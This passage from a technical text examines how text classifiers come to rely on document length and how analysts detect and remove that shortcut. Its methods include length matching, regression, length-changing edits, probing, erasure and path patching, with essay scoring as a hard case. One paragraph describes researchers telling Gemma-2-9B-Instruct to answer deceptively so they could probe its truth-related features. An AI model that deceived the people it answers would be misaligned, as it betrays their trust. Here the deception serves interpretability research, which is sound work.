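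Within a wide length bin, the positive examples may still be longer than the negative ones. In the study by Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, for example, the longest quarter of commands ranged from 174 to 853 characters. Narrower bins reduce this problem but can discard more data. When Saghir went from five bins to twenty, the Spam sample shrank from 64 to 56 texts per class, though the AUROC of trajectory radius stayed between 0.834 and 0.852.

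The analyst can check the balance by recomputing the length-only AUROC after matching. Saghir got 0.498 and 0.501 for two samples of online comments. A value near 0.5 suggests balance but does not prove it, because it can also occur when one class contains both the shortest and the longest documents in a bin. Matching on length leaves other differences between the classes in place. For example, the normal and unusual texts in Jailbreak come from different collections.

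### Regressing length out of a score

Regression keeps all the documents and adjusts their scores instead. The analyst fits a line that predicts the score from length, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and computes AUROC on the differences, called residuals.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared output length with other signals that might predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly. For Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, the number of hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.807. Output length alone reached 0.868, because shorter answers were more often correct. Longer answers also have more room for hedging words, so the hedging count may reflect length rather than the model's doubts.

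Althoubi replaced the counts and lengths with their ranks, so that the method doesn't depend on a straight-line relation between the raw values:

residual = rank of score − (a + b × rank of length)

The constants a and b come from the fitted line. With length regressed out, the AUROC of the hedging count fell to 0.474, so the count held no useful information beyond length. As a check, Althoubi regressed length out of length itself and got exactly 0.500. The adjustment can also raise a score, as it did for a probe of the model's internal states, which went from 0.466 to 0.510.

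Dividing the score by length is simpler but less reliable, because it assumes a particular relation between the two. In that analysis, the raw count of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.815, and the count per token still had an AUROC of 0.611. Some of the remaining signal may be a length effect that division failed to remove. Division can also remove too much. Dahlem and colleagues found that one measure of GPT-2's attention had a correlation of 0.78 with length, which became −0.61 after they divided the measure by the square root of length.

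Regression can overcorrect too. When length and label are related, a line fitted to both classes attributes part of the difference between the classes to length. Take a score that is unrelated to length within each class. Let Δs and ΔL be the differences between the class averages in score and length, and p the share of positive documents. The fitted slope is then b = p(1 − p) × Δs × ΔL / Var(L), and the difference between the classes after the adjustment is

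Δs − b × ΔL = Δs × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between label and length. In HaluEval r is 0.70, so regression would remove 49% of the difference between the classes from a score that never used length. Fitting the line within one class and applying it to both avoids this.

Overcorrection cannot explain the hedging result. About 96% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct and length had an AUROC of 0.868, which together imply an r of only about 0.26. At that r, regression would remove roughly 7% of a genuine difference, far too little to reduce 0.807 to 0.474.

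Althoubi also reports that, for Gemma-3-12B, regression moved the AUROC of the hedging count from 0.467 to 0.148. Ties may explain this drop, rather than hedging being a strong sign of a correct answer. If most of the answers contained no hedging words, their scores were identical before the adjustment, and subtracting even a small multiple of length would rank them by length alone, in reverse. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, and reversing it gives 0.107, which is close to 0.148. An AUROC far below 0.5 after regression is therefore a reason to check for ties before drawing any conclusion about the signal.

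Dahlem and colleagues combine regression with matching. They sort the answers into equally large length bins, each with at least 25 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, and regress length out of the scores within each bin. They then average the bins' AUROCs, weighted by number of pairs. The narrower range of lengths in each bin weakens the link between length and label, which reduces overcorrection, and the regression removes part of the length difference that remains after matching. The AUROC of length alone falls to about 0.50, and the AUROCs of their attention measures drop by up to 0.28. The measures they highlight still score between 0.62 and 0.84. But they report either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so their values can't fall below 0.5 and even a useless measure will usually score slightly above it.

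## Tests that change a document's length

Tests on unedited documents cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of other differences between long and short documents. To isolate the effect of length, an analyst has to change a document's length while trying to keep its meaning and label fixed, then measure how the prediction changes. Author, topic and source stay the same, so they cannot explain a change in the prediction. The edit may still have altered something besides length, so the test also needs a control.

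### The same reviews at different lengths

Baillargeon and colleagues ran this kind of test on the LSTM that had scored 7.0% on the Reverse-test after training on short positive and long negative reviews. They thought the LSTM might have scored so low because it was classifying by length, or because the Reverse-test reviews differed in content from the training reviews. Long positive reviews might, for example, contain more text about a product's drawbacks.

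They then edited the Reverse-test reviews to match the lengths in training. They truncated the long positive reviews and extended the short negative ones by appending a copy of each review to itself, and neither edit added information.

| Training data | Reversed lengths | Same reviews after the edit | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 94.1% | 92.8% | −1.3 |
| No overlap in length | 7.0% | 90.4% | +83.4 |
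| No overlap, with weight decay | 63.9% | 82.3% | +18.4 |

The LSTM trained on unaltered reviews is the control. It scored 94.1%, so the reviews are not especially hard, and its score dropped slightly after the edit, so the edit did not make them easier. If unfamiliar content had caused the other LSTM's errors, repeating that content would not have corrected them.

Truncation might have helped with long positive reviews by cutting off the unfamiliar part, but most short negative reviews also changed from wrong to right, and the edit removed nothing from them. The set has about as many negative reviews as positive ones, so an overall score of 90.4% means that the LSTM got at least about 81% of each class right, up from at most about 14% before the edit.

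A rule based on length alone would score close to 100% on the edited set, so the 90.4% is not evidence that this LSTM had learned to read sentiment. Some of the remaining errors may come from very short reviews. Adding one copy of a 40-token review to itself makes 80 tokens, still below the 90-token minimum for negative reviews in training. The 94.1% is one of the control scores that match RoBERTa's suspiciously well, so the 1.3-point drop is less certain than the 83.4-point rise.

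The size of the change shows how much a model relies on length. With weight decay, the LSTM gained 18.4 points from the edit, so it still used length, but far less than before.

### Flip rate and average score change

An analyst can also measure the effect of an edit without knowing the correct labels. Let xᵢ be one of N documents, x′ᵢ its edited version and p the predicted probability of one class. Then

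flip rate = (number of documents whose predicted label changes) / N

average score change = (1/N) × Σ [p(x′ᵢ) − p(xᵢ)]

Suppose an analyst has five reviews of 60 tokens and extends each to 120 tokens by appending a copy of the review. As a control, the analyst replaces the second half of each original review with a copy of its first half, which adds repetition but keeps the length at 60. The table gives the predicted probability that each review is negative.

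| Review | Original | Extended to 120 tokens | Control, still 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the longer versions of B and C change from positive to negative, so the flip rate is 40%. The average score change is +0.25. The control flips only C, a flip rate of 20%, and its average score change is +0.01. Repetition could therefore explain one of the two flips but hardly any of the change in score.

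The flip rate depends on how many documents lie near the threshold. Review A's score moved by 0.30 without changing its label, while C's label flipped in the control after its score moved by 0.07. The average change can hide large movements, since it would be zero if half the scores rose by 0.3 and half fell by 0.3. It helps to report flips separately for each direction, because a classifier that has learned "long means negative" should flip towards negative when documents get longer and towards positive when they get shorter.

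The edit also has to move the document across a length cut-off that the classifier uses. If the cut-off is 92 tokens, lengthening a review from 20 tokens to 60 will not change the prediction, so the analyst should try several target lengths.

### What else each edit changes

No edit changes length alone. The table lists five edits, their main side effects and a control for each.

| Edit | Side effect | Control |
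|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Removes evidence and may break off mid-sentence | Refill the shortened text to its old length with neutral text |
| Self-duplication | Repeats every sentence | Replace half the text with a copy of the other half |
| Neutral filler | Dilutes the evidence and may itself suggest a class | Try several fillers, and swap filler for text at constant length |
| Paraphrase to a target length | Changes style and corrects errors | Compare two rewrites instead of a rewrite and an original |
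| Masked-word insertion | Adds words that may change the meaning | Replace the same number of existing words |

A classifier trained on data without a length difference is a useful control for all five, as it was for the LSTM. But a developer with only one biased dataset may not be able to train that control.

Truncation can remove the sentence that decides the label, such as a verdict at the end of a review. Padding the truncated text with filler to its original length shows whether this happened. The score returns to its original value if length caused the change, and stays where it was after truncation if the missing text did. Truncation can also remove too little. Haroon's 50-word cap on Urdu news items left much of the length difference between the classes.

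Duplicating a document's own sentences keeps all the evidence, but the repetition itself can affect a classifier. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, tested detectors of machine-written Russian text on 60 documents. One was a set of classifiers that use 22 features of style and formatting rather than a transformer. Shortening the documents by 24% changed 4 of 464 decisions, while lengthening them by 25% with duplicated sentences changed 109, all from "machine" to "human".

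Kirichenko first attributed the changes to length but later withdrew that explanation. One feature measured how much the similarity between neighbouring sentences varied within a document. Duplication put identical sentences side by side, which raised this feature in all 60 documents, by a median of 7.86 standard deviations. Human texts in the training data had higher values of the feature, so the classifiers classified the edited documents as human. This measured change is much better evidence against the length explanation than the small effect of shortening, which would not by itself rule out length. A rule based on length can also respond to lengthening but not to shortening if most documents are already below its cut-off.

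Kirichenko also planned an edit that shortened texts by about a fifth without duplicating sentences or losing paragraph breaks. It failed a check set in advance because it still raised the similarity feature in too many documents, so Kirichenko never ran the classifiers on the edited texts. Appending a copy of the whole document, as Baillargeon and colleagues did, creates only one new pair of neighbouring sentences, but a classifier might react to the repetition in some other way.

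Neutral filler, such as a standard legal notice, lengthens a document without changing the original text. In a system with mean pooling, however, 60 tokens of filler added to a 60-token review will make up half of the average. This dilution should move confident scores for both classes towards the middle, whereas a length rule should move all scores towards the same class. Filler at the start also moves every later word to a new position, while filler at the end may be the only text that exceeds the maximum input size.

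A language model can rewrite a document to a target length and produce natural text, but it tends to change other things too. *RATE* (2024) demonstrates this with reward models, which score the quality of a text. It used film reviews in which those starting with a vowel had more typos. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it so that it no longer started with a vowel raised the score to −5.6, as if the vowel had lowered it by two points. But a second rewrite that restored the vowel also scored −5.6. The vowel had no effect, and the score had risen because the first rewrite also corrected the typos.

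The same method works for length. The analyst has the model shorten a long document, then expand the short version, and compares the two rewrites. Because the model wrote both, corrected spelling and smoother style largely cancel out. But details lost in the first rewrite will not return in the second, so the expanded version may contain less evidence than the original.

Masked-word insertion uses an encoder's ability to fill gaps. Baillargeon and Lamontagne developed it to create training data, but it could also serve as a test. To lengthen a review, they inserted mask tokens randomly and used RoBERTa to fill them with words. To shorten one, they replaced pairs of neighbouring words with a single mask, so that RoBERTa could join the text on either side into a sentence. They assumed the edits mostly preserved the labels, but an inserted "not" could reverse a review's meaning.

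These edits are also small. Insertions averaged 15% of a review's tokens, so a 60-token review grew to about 69. A review would typically need to start with about 80 tokens to cross the 92-token cut-off in the altered Amazon data. A test with a single round of insertions would therefore miss the length rule for most short reviews.

After any edit, the analyst should measure the input that reaches the classifier. Adding text to the end of a 600-token document has no effect on an encoder that reads only the first 512 tokens. But in one of Kirichenko's tests, removing a document's bold markers changed the result even though the cleaned text stayed the same. The cleaning software now treated some headings as ordinary prose, and the probability of machine authorship fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23.

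### Automated search and verification

An analyst who edits documents for length already suspects length. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for possible shortcuts and the edits that test them. They applied their method to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, the inference dataset, in four steps:

1. **Proposal.** GPT-4o, a large language model, looked at batches of unlabelled examples and suggested surface patterns that might correlate with a label. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. The prompt listed text length as one kind of pattern to consider.
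2. **Statistical filtering.** Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, then kept patterns whose correlation with a label also held in a separate part of the data. This reduced 625 suggestions from 5,000 examples to ten.
3. **Screening.** They checked whether each classifier chose the associated label too often on examples that contained the pattern but had a different label.
4. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between premise and hypothesis. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model judged the relation without seeing the label.

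A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it lowered the average probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points and the change was statistically significant. Nine of the ten patterns met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The pattern with the strongest correlation, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, did not meet it for either model. That test had only 27 pairs, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The three patterns that met the standard only for BERT are better evidence that models trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts.

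One of the ten patterns is a hypothesis with more than 1.5 times as many words as its premise. The odds that a pair is neutral are 3.26 times as high for pairs with this pattern as for other pairs. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed the pattern from 93 pairs, the predicted probability of "neutral" fell by an average of 11.1 percentage points. The effect was significant for both BERT and RoBERTa in all three training runs.

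This pattern depends on the relative lengths of the premise and hypothesis, not on the total sequence length. A 10-word premise with a 20-word hypothesis fits the pattern, but a 20-word premise with a 10-word hypothesis does not, although both inputs have 30 words. The result shows that classifiers can use a comparison between two lengths, but not that they use the total.

The 11.1 points may also include other effects. If an example contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the figure as an upper limit for each pattern. They compared originals with single rewrites, so their comparison still has the problem that RATE's second rewrite addresses. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited inference examples had kept their label. Shortening a hypothesis can also remove a detail that the premise does not support, and that detail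 may have made the pair neutral.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot responses and found several length patterns. In one part of the collection, the odds that a response was rejected were 6.39 times as high if it had more than 300 words. They did not test any model on these patterns.

### Stored information that a model does not use

If a probe can recover length from a classifier's hidden states, the classifier could be using length, but the probe doesn't show that it does. Earlier experiments on BERT showed that a probe can recover approximate length from a pretrained encoder, before the encoder is trained on any task with a length difference. A probe would therefore probably also find length in the RoBERTa model trained on unaltered reviews, which classified long and short reviews equally well.

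In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the information a probe can decode from a model can differ from the information that affects the model's answers. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and had it label factual statements "True" or "False". A probe could decode truth-related information from the model's hidden states. They split those states into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state as a combination of a few features. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how much small changes in them affected the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would produce fewer than one.

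The researchers then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown. This check would not work for a classifier, which always outputs one of its labels. An analyst could instead check that the classifier still labels documents correctly when length and content point to the same label.

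The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing features that were on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The probe-only features had some influence on the model, so the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a feature's importance to a probe is a poor guide to its importance to the model.

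### Removing the length direction

An analyst can test use more directly by erasing length from the hidden states and measuring how the predictions change. In the simplest version, a probe supplies a direction u, a vector of size 1 along which the hidden state h varies with length. If μ is the average hidden state, the erased state is

h′ = h − [u · (h − μ)] u

Every document now has the average value along u, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. *LIBERTy* (2026) describes LEACE, a more refined method that removes all linearly encoded information about a concept with as little distortion as possible. *LIBERTy* applies it only to concepts that can be absent, such as a symptom in a medical text, and treats erasure as ill-defined for others. Every document has a length, so the analyst cannot interpret the result as a prediction for a document "without length". Based on the formula,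 a more modest interpretation is that the classifier receives the same length signal for every document.

Erasing any direction can damage a model, so the analyst should also erase random directions. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared erasures of negation, sentiment and entailment in BERT with random erasures of matching size, but did not test length.

However, a random control cannot show whether the length direction also carries useful content. Ravuru and Srivastava had this problem with film reviews. When they edited particular sentiment words out of the reviews but preserved the sentiment, BERT's predictions barely changed. Yet erasing the corresponding directions with LEACE lowered accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22%, because this also removed information about sentiment itself. Likewise, if all long training reviews are negative, the directions for length and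 sentiment may be hard to tell apart, and a large drop in accuracy would not show which one the classifier had used. A small change can also mislead, because LEACE removes only linear information and later layers may recover length from what remains.

### Tracing a shortcut through the network

Researchers use component tracing to look for the parts of a network that carry a shortcut from the input to the prediction. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) applied it to a shortcut based on actors' names. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small decoder model, to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. Although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor's name in positive test reviews with the name added to negative training reviews lowered accuracy from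 84% to 54%.

They used path patching to find the components responsible. They ran the model on a review with the shortcut name, then on the same review with a random name, and stored every component's output from the second run. They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's output with its stored value. If the prediction changed, that component helped carry the effect of the name. They found a few attention heads in the last layers, especially one in layer 11, that attended to the name and pushed the prediction towards a label. The first feed-forward layer supplied much of the information these heads used.

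To test whether these components were enough to produce the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues then ran reviews with a random name but inserted the signals that the shortcut name had produced in the components. This reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. With the heads switched off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. These components therefore carry most of the shortcut and contribute little else to the task, although other parts of the model must produce a substantial part of the effect.

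Nobody appears to have traced input length through a text classifier in this way. Moon and colleagues changed length-related units in language models, but they studied the length of generated text. Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained parts of RoBERTa separately and found which parts can learn a length rule, but this doesn't show which components carry the rule in a model trained as a whole.

Path patching is also harder to use for length than for names, because it works most easily when both inputs have the same number of tokens. Eshuijs and colleagues chose random names that kept the token counts equal. When two versions of a document differ in length, most tokens in one have no exact counterpart in the other. In RoBERTa, however, the classification token always comes first, so an analyst could replace the attention heads' outputs at that token alone. This would show which heads deliver length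 information to it, but not how earlier layers compute that information from the other tokens.

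## Telling a length shortcut from other effects of length

A classifier can do worse on short documents than on long ones, or favour one class among long documents, without having learned a length shortcut. Short texts may contain too little evidence. Long texts may exceed the input limit or the lengths seen in training. Length may correlate with real differences in content, or it may be part of what the label measures. The remedy depends on the explanation. For example, removing a length cue won't help if the texts contain too little evidence.

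### Too little evidence in short texts

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of AI-written text on linguistic features, including word and paragraph counts. They then examined one detector's errors on 10,000 texts.

| Text and predicted label | Number | Mean words | Median words | Mean paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, labelled human | 967 | 421 | 212 | 24.7 |
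| Human, labelled AI | 2,753 | 221 | 171 | 4.1 |
| AI, labelled AI | 6,141 | 243 | 198 | 5.4 |
| AI, labelled human | 139 | 177 | 183 | 13.2 |

A rule such as "short means AI" would cause errors on short human texts and long AI texts. Here the misclassified texts are the shorter ones in both classes, which is better explained by short texts giving the detector too little evidence. Pudasaini and colleagues also give this explanation, and add that the detector favours the AI label, which it gave to 74% of the human texts. The means exaggerate the difference in length between misclassified and correctly classified texts, because some very long human texts raise the mean. The medians differ by only 41 words in one class and 15 in the other.

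The detector's errors vary with paragraph count in the way expected of a shortcut. The human texts it labelled AI had few paragraphs, and the AI texts it labelled human had more paragraphs than the AI texts it caught. The detector seems to have learned that AI texts have few paragraphs, which is a rule about formatting rather than sequence length.

### Texts beyond the model's range

Essays by older students often exceed a model's maximum input size. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, warn that a model can't fully judge the organisation of a truncated essay. The resulting errors come from the missing text, regardless of the essay's correct score.

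A model can also fail on texts that fit within its input limit but differ in length from its training data. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained transformers to make simple edits, such as copying or reversing, to strings made from two distinct characters. The training strings were 11 to 15 characters long. The copying model was always right on new strings in that range, but it copied only 62.6% of shorter strings correctly and none of those with 16 to 20 characters. The models for the other five edits also scored 0% on the longer strings.

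Variš and Bojar found a similar problem in English–Czech translation. They trained a separate model for each range of sentence lengths, and each did best on test sentences about as long as its training sentences. A model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced translations up to ten times too long when the correct translation had 10 tokens or fewer.

These models had no classes that length could predict, so their failures were not length shortcuts. Variš and Bojar attribute the errors to the length of the output rather than the input. A classifier outputs a single label, so it can't fail in quite this way, but it may still behave unpredictably at input lengths missing from its training data.

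### Length that comes with content or belongs to the label

Long documents often contain more of something relevant to the label, as when long functions contain more risky code. Long essays tend to contain more words that link ideas, such as "however", and a scorer could reward those words without measuring length.

In other tasks, length is part of the category itself, as with the expert opinions in the arbitration archive.

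The table compares these explanations with a length shortcut. It assumes that each one acts alone.

| Explanation | Accuracy by class and length | Length-matched evaluation | Length edits | Reverse-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length shortcut | Rises with length in one class and falls in the other | Well below the ordinary score | Predictions move towards the class that the new length suggests | Far below the Gap-test, possibly below chance |
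| Too little evidence | Low for short texts, usually in both classes | Low in the shortest groups | Filler changes little, but cutting evidence causes errors | Similar to the Gap-test, unless the classifier has a default label |
| Truncation or unseen lengths | Low beyond a certain length, in one or both classes | Low in the groups outside the model's range | Errors appear when a text leaves that range | Similar to the Gap-test for texts within the range |
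| Related content | Can look like a shortcut | Falls if matching also removes the content difference | Little change if the content stays the same | Can fall, because these texts may also have unusual content |
| Length is part of the label | Can look like a shortcut | Falls, because matching removes valid information | Predictions change, and the correct label may change too | Can fall, because these texts are unusual for their class |

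The last explanation, that length is part of what the label means, is the hardest to rule out because the classifier may make the same predictions as it would with a shortcut. To test it, the analyst has to ask people to label the edited documents. If people keep the original labels while the classifier changes its predictions, length was not part of what the label means.

### Working through an ambiguous result

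Suppose a review classifier gives these results on a test set with equal numbers in every group.

| Length | Negative reviews labelled correctly | Positive reviews labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 55% | 90% |
| Medium | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 90% | 90% |

The classifier may have learned to associate length with negative reviews. This would explain its errors on short negative reviews, and long positive reviews might still be classified correctly because they contain enough positive evidence to outweigh their length. Alternatively, the classifier may not use length and may label a review positive whenever the text contains too little negative evidence.

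Neither a reversed test set nor length-matched evaluation distinguishes a length shortcut from a default label. Accuracy is 72.5% on short negative and long positive reviews together, against 90% on long negative and short positive ones, but either explanation would produce this gap. Under both explanations, the classifier can also distinguish positive from negative reviews of equal length, and does so better when the reviews are long.

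To decide between the two explanations, the analyst adds length without adding evidence, padding the short negative reviews with neutral filler until they are as long as the long ones. Accuracy on the padded reviews should stay near 55% if the classifier lacked evidence, but rise if it uses length. A rise to 70% would suggest that length explains 15 points of the 35-point accuracy gap between short and long negative reviews, and that evidence explains most of the rest.

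As in any filler test, the analyst should try several kinds of filler. Diluting the evidence in this case would push uncertain reviews towards the default positive label, so it could hide a weak length rule but couldn't produce the rise expected from such a rule.

### Bias from the length of the answer

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) describes a different problem, label length bias, which can affect language models that classify by generating a label's name. It concerns the number of tokens in the label, such as "Sports" or "Business & Finance", rather than in the document.

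The probability of a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token tends to lower it. Suppose "Sports" is one token with a probability of 0.20, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.95. Their product is 0.14, so the model chooses "Sports". Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities corrects for the number of tokens, but it raises the score of "Business & Finance" to 0.52, partly because "Finance" is easy to predict after "Business &". The model may now choose the longer label too often.

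Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore divide each label's geometric mean by its value for inputs without content, such as an empty string or "N/A". With five examples in the prompt, each model's average macro F1 was 6.9 to 8.8 points higher than with the next-best method. Renaming the labels is a simple way to check for this bias, but changing the document's length is not. A classifier with an ordinary classification head can't have the bias because it doesn't generate label names.

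### Essay scoring

Essay scoring is a hard case because researchers disagree about whether length should count. The usual measure of agreement with human raters is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human scores i and the model scores j, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and K is the number of possible scores. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. An error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.

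Human scores correlate strongly with essay length in the standard datasets. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, report an average correlation of 0.70 across the eight writing tasks in ASAP, a collection of essays by US school students, and 0.59 for essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks* (2016) found a correlation of only 0.3 on its ASAP test set and concluded that length had no strong effect. But ASAP's score ranges run from 0–3 to 0–60, so a correlation calculated over all its tasks could be weak even if the correlation within each task is strong.

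Jeon and Strube tested whether a trained scorer benefits from length. Their recurrent network averaged its outputs hₜ over the n words of an essay. They then divided the sum by n̄, the average essay length for the task, instead of by n:

(1/n̄) Σ hₜ = (n/n̄) × (1/n) Σ hₜ

With this change, the average vector is halved for an essay of half the average length, so the vector's size gives the network information about length. QWK rose from 0.736 to 0.766 on ASAP, about the same as more complex networks of the time (0.764), but did not improve on TOEFL.

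Jeon and Strube suggest that the earlier networks may also have benefited from length, but their results for each task weaken this argument. About 70% of the total gain came from one ASAP task, where QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706. They describe the correlation between length and score in that task as rather low. A version with a pretrained transformer gained almost nothing.

### Language models that follow length less than raters do

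Recent language models often score essays without training on human scores. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 1,199 ASAP essays. The best model's agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.388. A length-only baseline gave the shortest essay in each task the lowest score, the longest the highest, and the others scores in between. Its QWK was 0.523, compared with 0.769 between two human raters. The baseline requires knowing the lengths of the whole batch in advance, but the best model's scores used the same kind of rescaling.

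Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested larger models on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection scored from 1 to 6. After calibration on 100 human-scored essays, length alone reached 0.688, while the best of the 18 models with public weights reached 0.604. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, with a confidence interval from 0.588 to 0.853.

In both studies, the models tended to score short essays too high and long ones too low compared with the human raters. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, the typical model gave the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too much and the longest fifth 0.78 points too little. A model that overused length would do the opposite, so errors that change with length don't necessarily indicate a length shortcut. Part of the trend in these studies arises because the models rarely gave extreme scores, while human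 raters gave many short essays low scores and many long ones high scores.

Human scores in that sample had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with a median of 0.42 for the models. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found a similar difference on ASAP 2.0, with 0.71 for humans and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-70B. They suggest that the model follows the rubric's content criteria more closely than human raters do.

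A simpler explanation is that the models imitate human raters imperfectly. If a model's scores were human scores plus random error, their correlation with length would be roughly the correlation between human scores and length multiplied by the correlation between model scores and human scores. For Rangel and Davalos's typical model, this is 0.73 × 0.53 = 0.39, close to the observed 0.42. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that the models judge content more strictly.

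This explanation fails for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. Kucia and colleagues found that essay length had a correlation of 0.33 with the model's scores but only 0.18 with human scores. Random error can't make the correlation stronger, so on these essays the model must respond to length or to something correlated with it. On a third collection, DREsS, the two correlations were almost equal (0.39 and 0.37).

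### Whether a scorer should use length

*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes two views of why raters favour longer essays. One is that length is a reasonable sign of quality, because a writer needs space to develop an argument, and writing more in a foreign language shows fluency. The other is that raters are biased and reward length for its own sake.

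Researchers tried to separate raters' bias toward long essays from real differences in quality, using essays by students in Germany and Switzerland. Length predicted expert scores even after controlling for English proficiency, which suggests some bias. But the measures of proficiency were grades, reading, listening and the students' confidence in their own writing. None directly measured how well a student argued, so longer essays may still have been better in ways the controls missed.

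In a second study, 84 trainee teachers rated essays chosen so that length and expert score were unrelated. The trainees valued length less than the experts had, but this doesn't show which group was right. If the experts overvalued length, a long essay with the same expert score as a short one would be weaker in other respects, and the trainees may have noticed those weaknesses.

There is a practical case for letting a scorer use length. When Rangel and Davalos combined length with the scores of their three best models, QWK reached 0.758, slightly above the 0.745 reported for pairs of human raters. If the link between length and score is stable, a scorer that ignores length discards useful information.

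Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, argues that the link between length and score comes mostly from the test format. From several sets of essays, Perelman estimates that length explains 40–60% of the variation in scores when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. The sets differed in more than the time allowed, and a word limit can weaken the correlation by making the lengths more alike. Still, a scorer trained on 25-minute essays could give length far too much weight when grading coursework. Perelman also quotes Attali and Burstein, who worked on the commercial scoring system e-rater, on a scorer that uses only length: "Clearly, such a system is not valid".

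People who hold the two positions can agree on the data but disagree about whether the link between length and label would survive a change of source or of the writers' incentives. Rangel and Davalos tested a limited change of source by fitting the length rule on six essay topics and applying it to the seventh. Average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.67, but it fell to 0.49 on the topic with the longest essays. Neither they nor Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when writers change length strategically. Students who learn that longer essays score higher can pad their essays, which weakens the link. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a feature in consequential decisions, although they recommend reporting a length-only baseline.

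The answer may differ for other documents. Expert opinions would probably be long in another arbitration archive too, and experts have little reason to change the length of their opinions to influence a document classifier. The link in the insurance files might also hold at another insurer, but it would still help little in a claim's first months.

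## Removing the length cue and checking the result

The most direct way to remove a length shortcut is to change the training documents until length no longer predicts the label. A developer can also change the training method or correct the classifier's scores afterwards.

### Dropping or editing training documents

Baillargeon and Lamontagne tried two ways to remove the length cue from reviews they had altered so that the two classes partly overlapped in length. In one, they dropped every review outside the length range both classes shared. In the other, they used RoBERTa's masked-word edits to lengthen reviews from the short class and shorten reviews from the long class. The table gives accuracy on the original test set, from one run of each method.

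| Reviews | Overlap in training | No remedy | Reviews dropped | Reviews edited | Overlap after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% | 84% |
| Amazon | 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 65% |
| Amazon | 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% | 46% |
| Amazon | 0% | 53.2% | Impossible | 62.8% | 24% |
| Yelp | 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% | 89% |
| Yelp | 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% | 62% |
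| Yelp | 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% | 40% |
| Yelp | 0% | 56.0% | Impossible | 69.0% | 15% |

Dropping reviews restored accuracy to about that of a model trained on the full dataset. Baillargeon and Lamontagne did not score these models on the Reverse-test, but their overall accuracy suggests that they relied little on length. The Gap-test makes up 53.4% of Amazon's test set, so even a model with a perfect Gap-test score would need almost 90% on the Reverse-test to reach 95.2% overall.

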